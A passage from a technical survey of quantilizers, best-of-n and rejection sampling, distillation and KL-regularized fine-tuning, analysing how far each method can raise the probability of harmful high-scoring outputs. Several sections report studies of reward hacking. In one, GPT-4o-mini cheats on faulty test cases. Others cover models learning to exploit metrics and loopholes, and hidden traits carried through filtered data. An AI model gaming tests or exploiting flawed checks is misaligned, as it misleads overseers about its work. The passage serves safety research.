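| H to J combined | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0 |

Best-of-5 has an expected profit of 19.3 and an expected hidden cost of 12.25, compared with 22 and 12.5 for the quantilizer. Best-of-5 earns less because it sometimes picks plan E or F when the five draws include nothing better, but it still picks the sham orders almost as often as the quantilizer does.

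### A quantilizer with a random q

Best-of-n is also a quantilizer whose q changes from one use to the next. If the second-best of the n draws is at percentile v, the best draw follows the base distribution restricted to responses above v, because the draws are independent and we know only that the best one scores higher. A quantilizer with q = 1 − v samples from the same distribution.

The value of q therefore depends on where the second-best draw happens to fall. Subtracting each percentile from 1 gives n independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q is the second smallest of them. It follows a Beta(2, n−1) distribution, whose density is

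n(n−1) q (1−q)^(n−2).

Multiplying by 1/q and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the mean of 1/q:

∫ n(n−1)(1−q)^(n−2) dq = n.

A response at percentile u is above the cutoff when q exceeds 1 − u. Integrating 1/q over those values, weighted by the density of q, gives n u^(n−1), the ratio derived earlier. The top response is above every cutoff, so its ratio is the full mean of 1/q, which is n. The same averaging gives the cost bound. For each q, the hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, so the average is at most n times the base cost.

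For n = 10, q averages 2/11, or about 0.18. A quantilizer with q fixed at that average would have a cap of 5.5. Best-of-10 has a cap of 10 because its cap is the mean of 1/q, which small values of q raise sharply. q is below 0.1 about 26% of the time and below 0.01 about 0.4% of the time.

### Best-of-10 against three quantilizers

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average of ln(n u^(n−1)) over its own outputs. For those outputs, uⁿ is evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so ln u averages −1/n and

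KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The output of best-of-n sampling has a mean percentile of n/(n+1) among base responses ranked by score. This is also the probability that it outscores another random base response, because the n candidates and that response are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to score highest.

A quantilizer has a mean percentile of 1 − q/2, a largest ratio of 1/q and a KL divergence of ln(1/q). The table compares best-of-10 with three quantilizers, each matched to it on one of these measures.

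| Method | Mean percentile | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Outputs in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 90.9 | 10 | 1.40 | 65% |
| Quantilizer with the same largest ratio (q = 0.1) | 95.0 | 10 | 2.30 | 100% |
| Quantilizer with the same KL (q ≈ 0.246) | 87.7 | 4.1 | 1.40 | 41% |
| Quantilizer with the same mean percentile (q ≈ 0.182) | 90.9 | 5.5 | 1.70 | 55% |

The quantilizer is better than best-of-10 if distance from the base distribution is measured by the largest ratio. With a cap of 10, its mean percentile is 95.0, compared with 90.9 for best-of-10, and it can match best-of-10 with a cap of only 5.5. Best-of-10 is better if distance is measured by KL divergence, because a quantilizer with the same divergence of 1.40 nats has a mean percentile of only 87.7. The two measures disagree because KL divergence averages the log ratio over outputs, and many of best-of-10's outputs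 have ratios well below 10, while every output of the 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of exactly 10.

The largest ratio is the more relevant measure for Taylor's purpose because the designers don't know which responses carry the hidden cost. Suppose all the harm lies in the top 1% of scores because an error in the score has pushed bad responses up. Best-of-10 returns a response from this group 9.6% of the time and the 0.1-quantilizer does so 10% of the time, but the quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 does so only 4.1% of the time. So two policies with equal KL divergence can differ by more than a factor of two in the harm they do.

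### Results on KL divergence and win rate

Researchers usually judge a method by how much reward or win rate it gains for a given KL divergence. Many papers treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output and its divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps increasing without limit. The ratio of the better output's best-of-n probability to its base probability also stays below 2, because the base probability is 0.5.

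The formula is usually accurate for long responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0002 nats for n = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The formula is much less accurate for prompts with one obvious short answer. In a test on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it gave values well above the true divergence even at n ≈ 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Similarly, n/(n+1) is only an upper bound on the win rate, with a gap of at most (n−1)δ/2.

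Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with drawing responses until one passes a score threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. In their examples, best-of-n had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence, which agrees with the table.

Gui and colleagues derived the policy with the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence. The ratio of its probabilities to the base model's is proportional to e^(cu), where u is the percentile and c sets the strength of selection. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the optimal win rate for every n, with the widest gap at n = 2. At n = 10, the optimal policy's mean percentile is 90.95 by their formula, compared with 90.91 for best-of-10. However, the optimal policy has a slightly weaker cost bound, because its largest probability ratio is about 11, compared with 10 for best-of-10.

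Sessa and colleagues show that, if scores are continuous, best-of-n is the exact optimum for a different reward, the average logarithm of the percentile, with a KL penalty of weight 1/(n−1). With a finite list of responses, the reward needs a small correction. The logarithm penalizes bad responses much more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the 1st to the 11th percentile adds 2.4 to this reward, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.11. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis and the use of ranks alone make the percentile reward harder to exploit than a raw score.

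None of this settles how well best-of-n does when the goal is a high average score, because the size of the scores then matters. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy for a given KL divergence as responses get longer and n grows exponentially with their length. The proof assumes a simplified language model without memory. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) removes such assumptions and calculates the highest average score any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit on one safety dataset and one summarization dataset. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, fell well short of it.

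### Optimality when the score has errors

In those comparisons, the score is the goal. Two other papers evaluate best-of-n by the true reward when the selection uses only an imperfect score. They reach different conclusions because they measure success differently.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the average true reward and assume that the score has a small mean squared error on base responses. They compare each method with a better policy the developer would like to match. If the largest ratio of this policy's probabilities to the base model's is modest, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method could. Under a weaker condition that limits only the policy's average ratio, best-of-n can fall short, and past some value of n more draws make the result worse. Their alternative uses a form of rejection sampling that penalizes large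 ratios, and it does not get worse as n grows.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure the win rate instead. Let ε be the average disagreement between the score and the true reward on which of two random base responses is better. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so if one of the two responses comes from best-of-n, the average disagreement is at most nε. This is the earlier cost bound with disagreement as the hidden cost. For example, if the score misranks 1% of base pairs, it misranks at most 10% of pairs in which one response comes from best-of-10.

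A small n keeps this error low but limits how closely best-of-n can match a better policy. The loss from a cap of M depends on how much of that policy's probability exceeds M times the base probability. For example, if the better policy gives a response a probability of 0.3, the base probability is 0.01 and M is 10, the excess is 0.2. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, best-of-n balances the two losses as well as any method that only samples and scores responses, up to a logarithmic factor.

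The disagreement between the two papers matters for safety because it concerns rare, serious errors. Sriraman and Block explain that the examples behind Huang and colleagues' less favourable result give the score large errors on a small set of unlikely responses, and that such errors hardly change the win rate. Taylor's hidden cost can take this form. A win rate counts a response that crashes the stock exchange as one lost comparison, the same as a clumsy sentence. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal by win rate and still do serious harm, so the case for its safety must rest on the cap and a safe base distribution.

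### Random picks from the best k

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that does not get worse as the number of draws increases. It maximizes the expected score minus a penalty on any probability above a cap of M times the base probability. If scores lie between 0 and R, and the penalty is R per unit of excess probability, exceeding the cap never raises the expected score by more than the penalty. Some policy within the cap is therefore optimal, and by Taylor's theorem it is the quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block derive the same policy with a different proof and do not cite Taylor's paper.

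To approximate this quantilizer, they draw n responses and pick one at random from the best k, where k is n/M rounded up. Each draw that reaches the shortlist has a 1/k chance of being returned, so each of the n draws contributes at most γ(y)/k to the probability of y. That probability is therefore at most n/k times γ(y), whatever method produces the shortlist. The random-q argument also applies. Given the draw ranked k + 1, the k draws above it are independent samples from the responses that score higher. Here q follows a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution, and the mean of 1/q is n/k.

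Picking from the best 10 of 100 has the same cap as best-of-10. Its mean percentile is 94.6, and 88% of its outputs are in the top tenth, compared with 65% for best-of-10. Its KL divergence is about 2.0 nats. As n and k grow together, q settles near 0.1 and the method approaches the exact 0.1-quantilizer. Extra draws locate the cutoff more precisely without raising the cap, whereas in ordinary best-of-n every extra draw also raises the cap. The method takes more computing time, since this example generates 100 responses to return one.

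### Soft best-of-n

Another variant, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and chooses among them randomly, picking response i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is its score and λ is a temperature. It becomes ordinary best-of-n at very low temperatures and reproduces the base distribution at very high ones, where the scores stop affecting the choice. At every temperature, a response is at most n times as likely as under the base distribution, because the rule still selects one of n draws from that distribution.

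As n increases with λ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the distribution that KL-regularized fine-tuning aims for, in which the probability ratio is proportional to exp(r/λ). For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from this target to the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

(1/n) sinh²(1/(2λ)).

At λ = 0.5 this comes to about 0.14 nats for n = 10 and 0.014 for n = 100. The guarantee is much weaker at λ = 0.1, where reaching 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 draws. At this λ, the target distribution gives some responses very large ratios, which a small number of draws cannot reproduce.

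Unlike ordinary best-of-n, soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores, but it lets developers adjust the strength of selection smoothly. In an example with three possible responses, ordinary best-of-n stayed noticeably below the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50, while soft best-of-n came close to it with fewer draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to scores with errors and gives upper bounds on the KL divergence and the lost reward for both versions.

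### Distilling best-of-n into a model

Best-of-n takes n times as much compute to generate each answer. Distillation moves this extra compute to training by teaching a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. The trained model can come close to the best-of-n distribution on average, but the proof of the cap no longer applies because the model's answer is not selected from n base responses.

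Gui and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter model to generate eight responses to each prompt in dialogue and summarization tasks. With unlimited data, training on the best response alone would reproduce best-of-8 exactly, but in practice it improved the model only slightly. Training on the gap between the best and worst responses used the data better, but it allowed the model to lower the probability of both, as long as it lowered that of the worst one more. The lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, combines both kinds of training. It reached high win rates and changed response length much less than direct preference optimization (DPO) and a related method, which nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates. Estimates of KL divergence did not reflect these changes in length well, so a low estimate is weak evidence that a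 trained model has stayed close to its base.

Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, estimates each response's percentile by comparing it with a sample of base responses, 16 per prompt in their summarization experiments. It then trains the model to reduce a weighted average of the KL divergences in both directions between the model and best-of-n. To avoid a large n, it can work in rounds, each imitating best-of-2 from an earlier version of the model. Even if every round were perfect, the caps on how much a response's probability can grow would multiply, so ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. In practice, errors also carry over from each round to the next.

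A trained model can have a small average error and still make some responses far too likely. Suppose a model follows best-of-10 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes one particular response that has a base probability of one in a billion. The model gives that response about a million times its base probability, far above the cap of 10. The KL divergence from best-of-10 to the model is still only about 0.001 nats. If the response is near the top of the score range, the divergence in the other direction is about 0.01 nats.

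A weaker guarantee survives if hidden cost has a known maximum C. Let τ be the total variation distance between the trained model and best-of-n, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. Then

expected hidden cost ≤ n × (expected hidden cost under the base distribution) + τC.

In the example, τ is about 0.001, so a response that does 10,000 units of harm could add 10 units to the expected harm. Under best-of-10 itself, the same response would add at most 0.0001 units. A developer can compute the probability ratio of any response the trained model produces, and would probably find this one in a few thousand samples. If the model produced it only once in a million samples, such a test would almost always miss it, although its ratio would still be about 1,000.

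## Rejection sampling and training on accepted responses

Rejection sampling draws responses until one meets a fixed standard, whereas best-of-n draws a fixed number of responses. Rejection sampling is therefore an exact quantilizer, but its q depends on the prompt. Many researchers also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", as *ETS* (2025) notes.

### Sampling until a response passes

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that a draw from the base distribution passes. Rejection sampling returns a passing response y on the first draw with probability γ(y). It returns y on the second draw with probability (1 − p)γ(y), because the first draw must fail, and so on. Adding these up gives

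P(y) = γ(y) × (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = γ(y)/p.

Rejection sampling draws from the base distribution conditioned on passing. If a base response passes with probability p, this is the quantilizer with q = p for the two-level pass/fail ranking, so expected hidden cost is at most 1/p times that of the base distribution. The average number of draws needed to get a passing response is also 1/p, so the factor can be estimated by counting draws. If a prompt takes 50 draws on average, the factor is 50.

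In the trading example, plans A to D pass a check that requires an expected profit of at least $12,000, so sampling until a plan passes reproduces the 0.2-quantilizer.

### One threshold, many values of q

The designer of a quantilizer chooses q, which determines the cutoff score. If the designer fixes the threshold instead, q depends on what share of options reaches it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a "quantilising agent" with a fixed threshold, δ. The agent explores until it has visited every state of its environment, then settles in a random state whose observed reward is at least δ, so q is the share of states that reach δ. The agent loses little true reward when only a small fraction of states have a corrupted reward signal.

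Suppose half of the base responses to one prompt pass a check, but only one in 10,000 pass for another. Rejection sampling makes each passing response twice as likely on the first prompt and 10,000 times as likely on the second. If a harmful response passes the check and has a base probability of one in a million on both prompts, it appears once in 500,000 answers to the first and once in 100 answers to the second. The average pass rate understates this increase, because a rate of about 25% corresponds to a factor of four, while the two factors average 5,001.

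In practice, pass rates vary widely between problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. At the solve rates measured for each problem, ten tries per problem would solve only 61% of them, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96%.

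Accepted responses also tend to be worse where the pass rate is low. Suppose a check accepts every correct response and 1% of wrong ones. If half the base responses are correct, 99% of the accepted ones are correct. If one in 10,000 is correct, the check accepts about 1% of responses, and 99% of those are wrong. Drawing more samples does not solve this. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a correct response levels off at the proportion of accepted responses that are correct.

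### Capped retries and chosen percentiles

A developer can limit the factor by stopping after n tries. The sum above then has only n terms, so a passing response has a probability ratio of

P(y)/γ(y) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

No term exceeds 1, so the ratio is at most n. It also cannot exceed the full sum, 1/p, so the cap is the smaller of n and 1/p. Iyengar derives the same formula for a system that draws all n responses and picks one of the accepted ones at random.

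| Pass rate | Factor with no limit | Factor with 100 tries | Factor with 10 tries | Chance that all 10 tries fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 99.9% |

When every try fails, the system can return nothing or fall back on one of the failed responses. The fallback doesn't weaken the cap. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and in that case, under any selection rule, a response is at most n times as likely as it is among failing base responses. The ratio of a failed response's output probability to its base probability is therefore at most n(1 − p)^(n−1). This bound is at most n. It is also at most 1/p, because p times the bound is the probability that exactly one of the n tries passes.

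*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a system of this kind that works on one reasoning step at a time. The model scores each step it proposes, discards the step if the score is below a threshold, and tries again from the same point. After a fixed number of failures, it keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The developers set the threshold beforehand to produce a chosen rejection rate. This fixes q on average, but the pass rate will still be much lower at some points in the reasoning than at others. The caps of successive steps also multiply.

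To fix q for each prompt, a developer can sample responses to that prompt and set the threshold from their scores. If the threshold is the 11th-highest of 100 scores, the first new response to score above it has a factor of at most 10, for the same reason that a random pick from the best 10 of 100 does. Using the highest of the 100 scores would be a mistake because, although about 1% of the base distribution lies above it on average, the share is sometimes so small that the mean of 1/q is infinite when scores are continuous.

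A pass/fail check doesn't sort responses into percentiles, but a quantilizer can still use a q above the pass rate, p. With the tie rule from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 0.1-quantilizer on the prompt with a pass rate of one in 10,000 makes passing responses ten times as likely. They then appear 0.1% of the time, and the rest are failing responses in their usual proportions. Ten tries with a random fallback give almost the same distribution. Lowering q below p has no further effect, because the rule shares the probability among all passing responses, so each is still 1/p times as likely as before.

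### Conditioning on a high reward

Prediction can replace the repeated draws. Developers label each training example with its reward, train a model to predict the example from the label, and then ask for an example with a high label. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) introduced a method of this kind for reinforcement learning, based on the observation that even poor behaviour is a correct demonstration of how to earn a low reward. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor would produce

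P(y | high) = γ(y) × Pr(high | y)/Pr(high),

where γ is the distribution of the training examples. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for an exact target return. If the response fully determines the label, Pr(high | y) is either 0 or 1, and the result is the same as rejection sampling with a pass rate of Pr(high). If the label is noisy, the ratio is still at most 1/Pr(high). A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* accordingly points out that building a quantilizer is trivial when the training data include rewards, because one can condition on the top 5% of them.

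*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) does something close to this. It samples responses, sorts them by reward into five equal groups, and trains the model on each response with a token that identifies its group. At test time, the model generates text after the token for the top group. With GPT-2 and a reward for avoiding toxic language, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO.

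If the model learned the first round perfectly, it would be a 0.2-quantilizer over the whole pool of samples, but the pool mixes prompts, so q still varies between them. Lu and colleagues also add new samples from the top group to the pool and sort it again, which raises the standard each round. Their KL penalty averages over the original model's outputs, so it mainly penalizes the model for dropping common responses and does little to stop it from making a rare one far more likely.

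If no response reaches the threshold, rejection sampling never returns one, whereas a predictor conditioned on a reward absent from its training data still produces a response, which may not earn that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as extrapolation, because the training objective does not constrain what the model does outside its data. The error can also be large for rare rewards in the data, since the model was trained on few examples of them.

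Even exact conditioning can select for luck when the reward depends on chance. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with 100 options, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. One option reliably yields about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on a moderately high reward favours the reliable option, but conditioning on a reward very close to 1 favours the volatile ones, and the average reward falls below that of picking at random. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds conditioning on return promising mainly in deterministic settings with high-quality data. Text generation is deterministic in this sense, because each chosen token is added to the text. However, errors in the score can have the same effect as luck, especially if they are heavy-tailed.

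### Imitating the accepted responses

Rejection sampling requires many samples when few responses pass, so developers often train a model to imitate the accepted ones. Russo shows that the best possible imitator chooses each token with the probability it has among accepted responses that begin with the text so far. A language model that does this samples from the base distribution conditioned on passing, so it is a quantilizer with q = p for each prompt.

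Russo also proves that imitating successes exactly never lowers the success rate, and describes the method as conservative. The method gives the largest first-order improvement within a limit on the χ² divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio under the base distribution. But the size of this limit depends on the data. If each whole response counts as one action, the variance is 1/p − 1, or 9,999 when one response in 10,000 passes. So a method that is conservative in Russo's sense can still have a very weak cost bound.

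*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to reasoning. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out solutions to problems, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the new model. The model got less than 1% of two-digit additions right before training, and 89.5% of additions of up to five digits right after 16 rounds.

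When the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the answer, asked it for an explanation, and trained it on the explanation as if it had not seen the answer. These explanations are not sampled from the base distribution for the original prompt, so the bound does not cover them. In preliminary tests reported in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that this technique substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

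*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the best of K responses to each prompt instead of applying a fixed threshold. If one round is fitted exactly, the cap is K on every prompt, although the target is best-of-K rather than a quantilizer. RAFT fine-tunes the current model each round and stops when the reward levels off.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe fine-tuning on successful runs as a standard way to train AI agents. Several recent versions depart from the simple case in ways that matter for the bound:

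- Slinko and colleagues also use failed runs, training on the steps that a second model judges correct. This raised the share of software problems solved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for training on successful runs alone, but the target is no longer the base distribution conditioned on success.
- *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write program specifications, lets the model repair a rejected attempt using the reasons for its rejection. In one round, only 685 of 2,268 accepted attempts passed without repair. The others were not independent draws from the base distribution.
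- *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws its samples from a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning, then uses them to retrain an earlier checkpoint. Any bound is relative to the model that produced the samples, not the checkpoint.

### How repeated rounds compound

With exact fitting, repeating the same pass/fail check has no effect, because every response already passes after the first round. The total factor stays at 1/p and grows only if later rounds use a stricter standard. Suppose each round keeps the top 10% of the current model's responses. The second round then keeps the top 1% of the original distribution, and the fifth keeps the top 0.001%. Five rounds therefore amount to a quantilizer with q = 0.00001, which can make a response up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under the first model.

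Iteration removes most of the sampling that would otherwise discourage developers from using a very small q. Finding one response in the top 0.001% by rejection sampling in a single round takes 100,000 draws on average, whereas each of the five rounds needs about ten draws per accepted response.

The compounding continues even if each round trains from the original model, as in STaR, because the training data still come from the latest model. An exact fit to those data reproduces their distribution from any starting point. Singh and colleagues also restarted from the original model, to limit drift, and found that this preserved performance on other tasks much better than continuing from the latest model. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that such methods limit divergence only implicitly, through the number of rounds.

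Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer version in which people choose one of K samples and are more likely to choose those with higher reward. Each round multiplies a response's probability by less than K. With K = 4, as in image generators that offer four pictures, five rounds can multiply it by almost 1,024. If the rounds continue, the model converges to the highest reward level the first model could reach.

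Mixing in fresh samples from the original distribution can stop this growth. Suppose a fraction s of the training data comes from selection and the rest from the original distribution. If the largest ratio in one round is R, the largest ratio in the next is at most (1 − s) + sKR. When sK is below 1, the ratio stays at or below (1 − s)/(1 − sK) over any number of rounds. For K = 4 and s = 0.2, this limit is 4. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixed training still raises the average of exp(reward) above its original level.

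Later rounds often add little. Singh and colleagues saw gains on mathematics and programming diminish after a couple of rounds. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), the first round raised an agent's score on turn-based tasks from 51.5% to 71.0%, and the second lowered it to 68.5%. On streaming tasks, the score fell from 69.5% to 68.5% and then rose to 74.5%. With only 200 test cases, most of these differences are within the margin of error, though the first gain is not.

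### What a fitted model learns beyond its samples

All these factors assume an exact fit. A real model is trained on a limited number of accepted responses and has to generalize to other responses and prompts. Generalization makes the training useful, since a model that only reproduced its accepted solutions could not add new pairs of numbers. But it also lets the model give a high probability to responses that were rare under the base distribution and that no check has accepted.

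Russo shows that if the model's prediction loss on successful responses exceeds the minimum by Δ nats per response, its success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the exact imitator's. For Δ = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. The same inequality bounds the total variation distance between the two, so the weaker guarantee for distilled models applies, with its extra term for the worst possible harm. But the inequality does not limit the largest probability ratio, and it holds only on the distribution of prompts used to measure the loss.

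*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows how far a fitted model can depart from its target. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong, along with a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They kept only honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them without the encouraging prompt. An exact imitator of these solutions would never have cheated, but the fine-tuned model cheated more than the original. Half of the reasoning in the honest solutions mentioned the test cases, and the model seems to have learned to focus on them. Cheating fell when the researchers kept the encouraging prompt during training.

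The samples came from a different base distribution because the prompt changed, so this isn't a failure of ordinary rejection sampling. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports the reverse effect. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the best of 50 responses, as judged by an exploitable metric, made it exploit such metrics more often. Pairing the selected responses with a prompt that invited exploitation made it exploit them less often than before training. The check's choice of responses therefore doesn't fully determine what a model learns from them.

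Filtering may also miss traits not visible in the text. In *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026), a student model picked up a teacher's preference for a particular animal from paraphrases of unrelated text, despite strict filtering. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, and by nearly as much when the text contradicted that preference. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students built from the same model, as is usual in self-training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such transmission to LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains a small number of added parameters, so the effect may not occur with other techniques.

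Flaws in the check cause a more direct problem, which would remain even if the model fit the accepted responses exactly. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) compares training on accepted answers to mathematics problems with and without a loophole in the prompt. True accuracy was 48.4% without the loophole and 5.7% with it. Accuracy partly recovered when accepted answers that appeared to exploit the loophole were removed before training.

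### Is there a way to train a quantilizer?

In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training a quantilizer "an open problem". Rejection sampling with a percentile threshold can already sample from one, using any language model and score. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests avoiding the computation this requires by training a student model on the filtered data, as the methods above do. There is still no training procedure that guarantees a cap on the probability ratio of every response, including those that never appeared in training.

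A small q also leaves little data to learn from. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents to imitate human players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Training only on top-tier games gave the agents fewer games to learn from, so they generalized worse. Imitating all the games first and then fine-tuning on the best ones worked better. This is a practical way to approximate a quantilizer, but it comes with no bound.

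If the developer keeps the base model, one more round of rejection sampling can restore a cap. Let P̂ be the trained model's distribution and c the desired cap. The developer draws a response y from the trained model, accepts it with probability min(1, cγ(y)/P̂(y)), and otherwise draws again. If the overall acceptance rate is Z, each response's final probability is min(P̂(y), cγ(y))/Z, which is at most c/Z times its base probability.

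In the earlier example, a distilled best-of-10 model makes one very rare response far too likely. With c = 10, this step reduces that response's probability from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100 million, while rejecting only 0.1% of draws. The final cap is about 10.01. The step requires both models' probabilities for each complete response, and it becomes slow if the trained model has moved so far from the base that Z is small.

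## KL-regularized fine-tuning

KL-regularized fine-tuning performs the selection during training. It maximizes the score minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, an objective with an exact ideal solution. Like best-of-n, this solution makes high-scoring responses more likely, but it has no fixed cap on how much any one response's probability can increase.

### The ideal solution

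For a policy P, a base distribution γ and a score r, the training objective is

J(P) = (average score under P) − β × KL(P‖γ),

where β is the weight of the penalty and KL(P‖γ) is the KL divergence of P from γ. For each prompt, define the policy

P*(y) = γ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under γ, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(P*(y)/γ(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces r in the objective, the base probabilities cancel and leave

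J(P) = β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. P* is therefore the single best policy.

The probability ratio of a response under P* is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so it depends on the size of the score, whereas a quantilizer's ratio depends only on the response's rank. The table illustrates this difference for the trading program from the first section, comparing the 0.2-quantilizer with two KL-regularized policies that use expected profit as the score. One policy has the same largest ratio as the quantilizer, and the other has the same KL divergence.

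| Policy | Probability of sham orders | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.05 | 22 | 12.5 |
| KL optimum with the same largest ratio (β = 57) | 0.05 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| KL optimum with the same KL divergence (β = 20.4) | 0.49 | 53.5 | 122 |

Plan A, the sham orders, has by far the highest profit, so the exponential raises its probability by the largest factor. Keeping its ratio down to five requires a β so large that the other plans' probabilities hardly change, so the second policy earns about half as much as the quantilizer. The third policy has the same KL divergence from the human traders as the quantilizer, but it places sham orders almost every other day. If plan A's profit were 1,000 instead of 100, the quantilizer would behave the same, while the policy with β = 57 would choose plan A more than 99.999% of the time.

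The response with the highest score has the largest ratio under P*. The ratio is unbounded if scores are. If scores lie between 0 and B, then Z is at least 1 and no ratio exceeds exp(B/β), so the cost bound holds with exp(B/β) in place of 1/q. A model that writes texts of limited length can produce only finitely many, so a highest score always exists, but nobody knows what it is.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

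The formula for P* has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the score, and P* as the posterior. Training approximates this posterior, since maximizing J is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from P to P*.

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the expected score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

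Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. A decision-maker with a correct score should take the best action, and developers who want variety could reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when only one output matters, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the most likely output is often poor. A quantilizer's designer wants to avoid collapse for a different reason, namely that the score may be wrong.

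The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, such as fine-tuning or rejection sampling. Developers can choose the wrong target or approximate a good one badly. If the evidence is certain, so that a response either passes or is impossible, the posterior is the base distribution conditioned on passing, which is a quantilizer. The KL penalty softens this evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 work on using language models as predictors, a weak penalty amounts to treating the evidence as close to absolute truth, while a strong one produces only a modest update.

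For a pass/fail check that gives scores of 1 and 0, the ratio of a passing response is

1 / (p + (1 − p) exp(−1/β)),

where p is the pass rate. The ratio is below both 1/p and exp(1/β). At a pass rate of one in 10,000 and β = 0.1, passing responses become about 6,900 times as likely, compared with 10,000 times under rejection sampling, and 31% of the output still fails. In this case the KL optimum is a blurred quantilizer. Its ratio takes only two values, but the lower one is not zero.

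Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This pattern would follow if base scores were normally distributed and training passed through the optimal policies for smaller and smaller β. The average score under P* would then exceed the base average by exactly σ√(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the base scores.

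### What a KL limit allows

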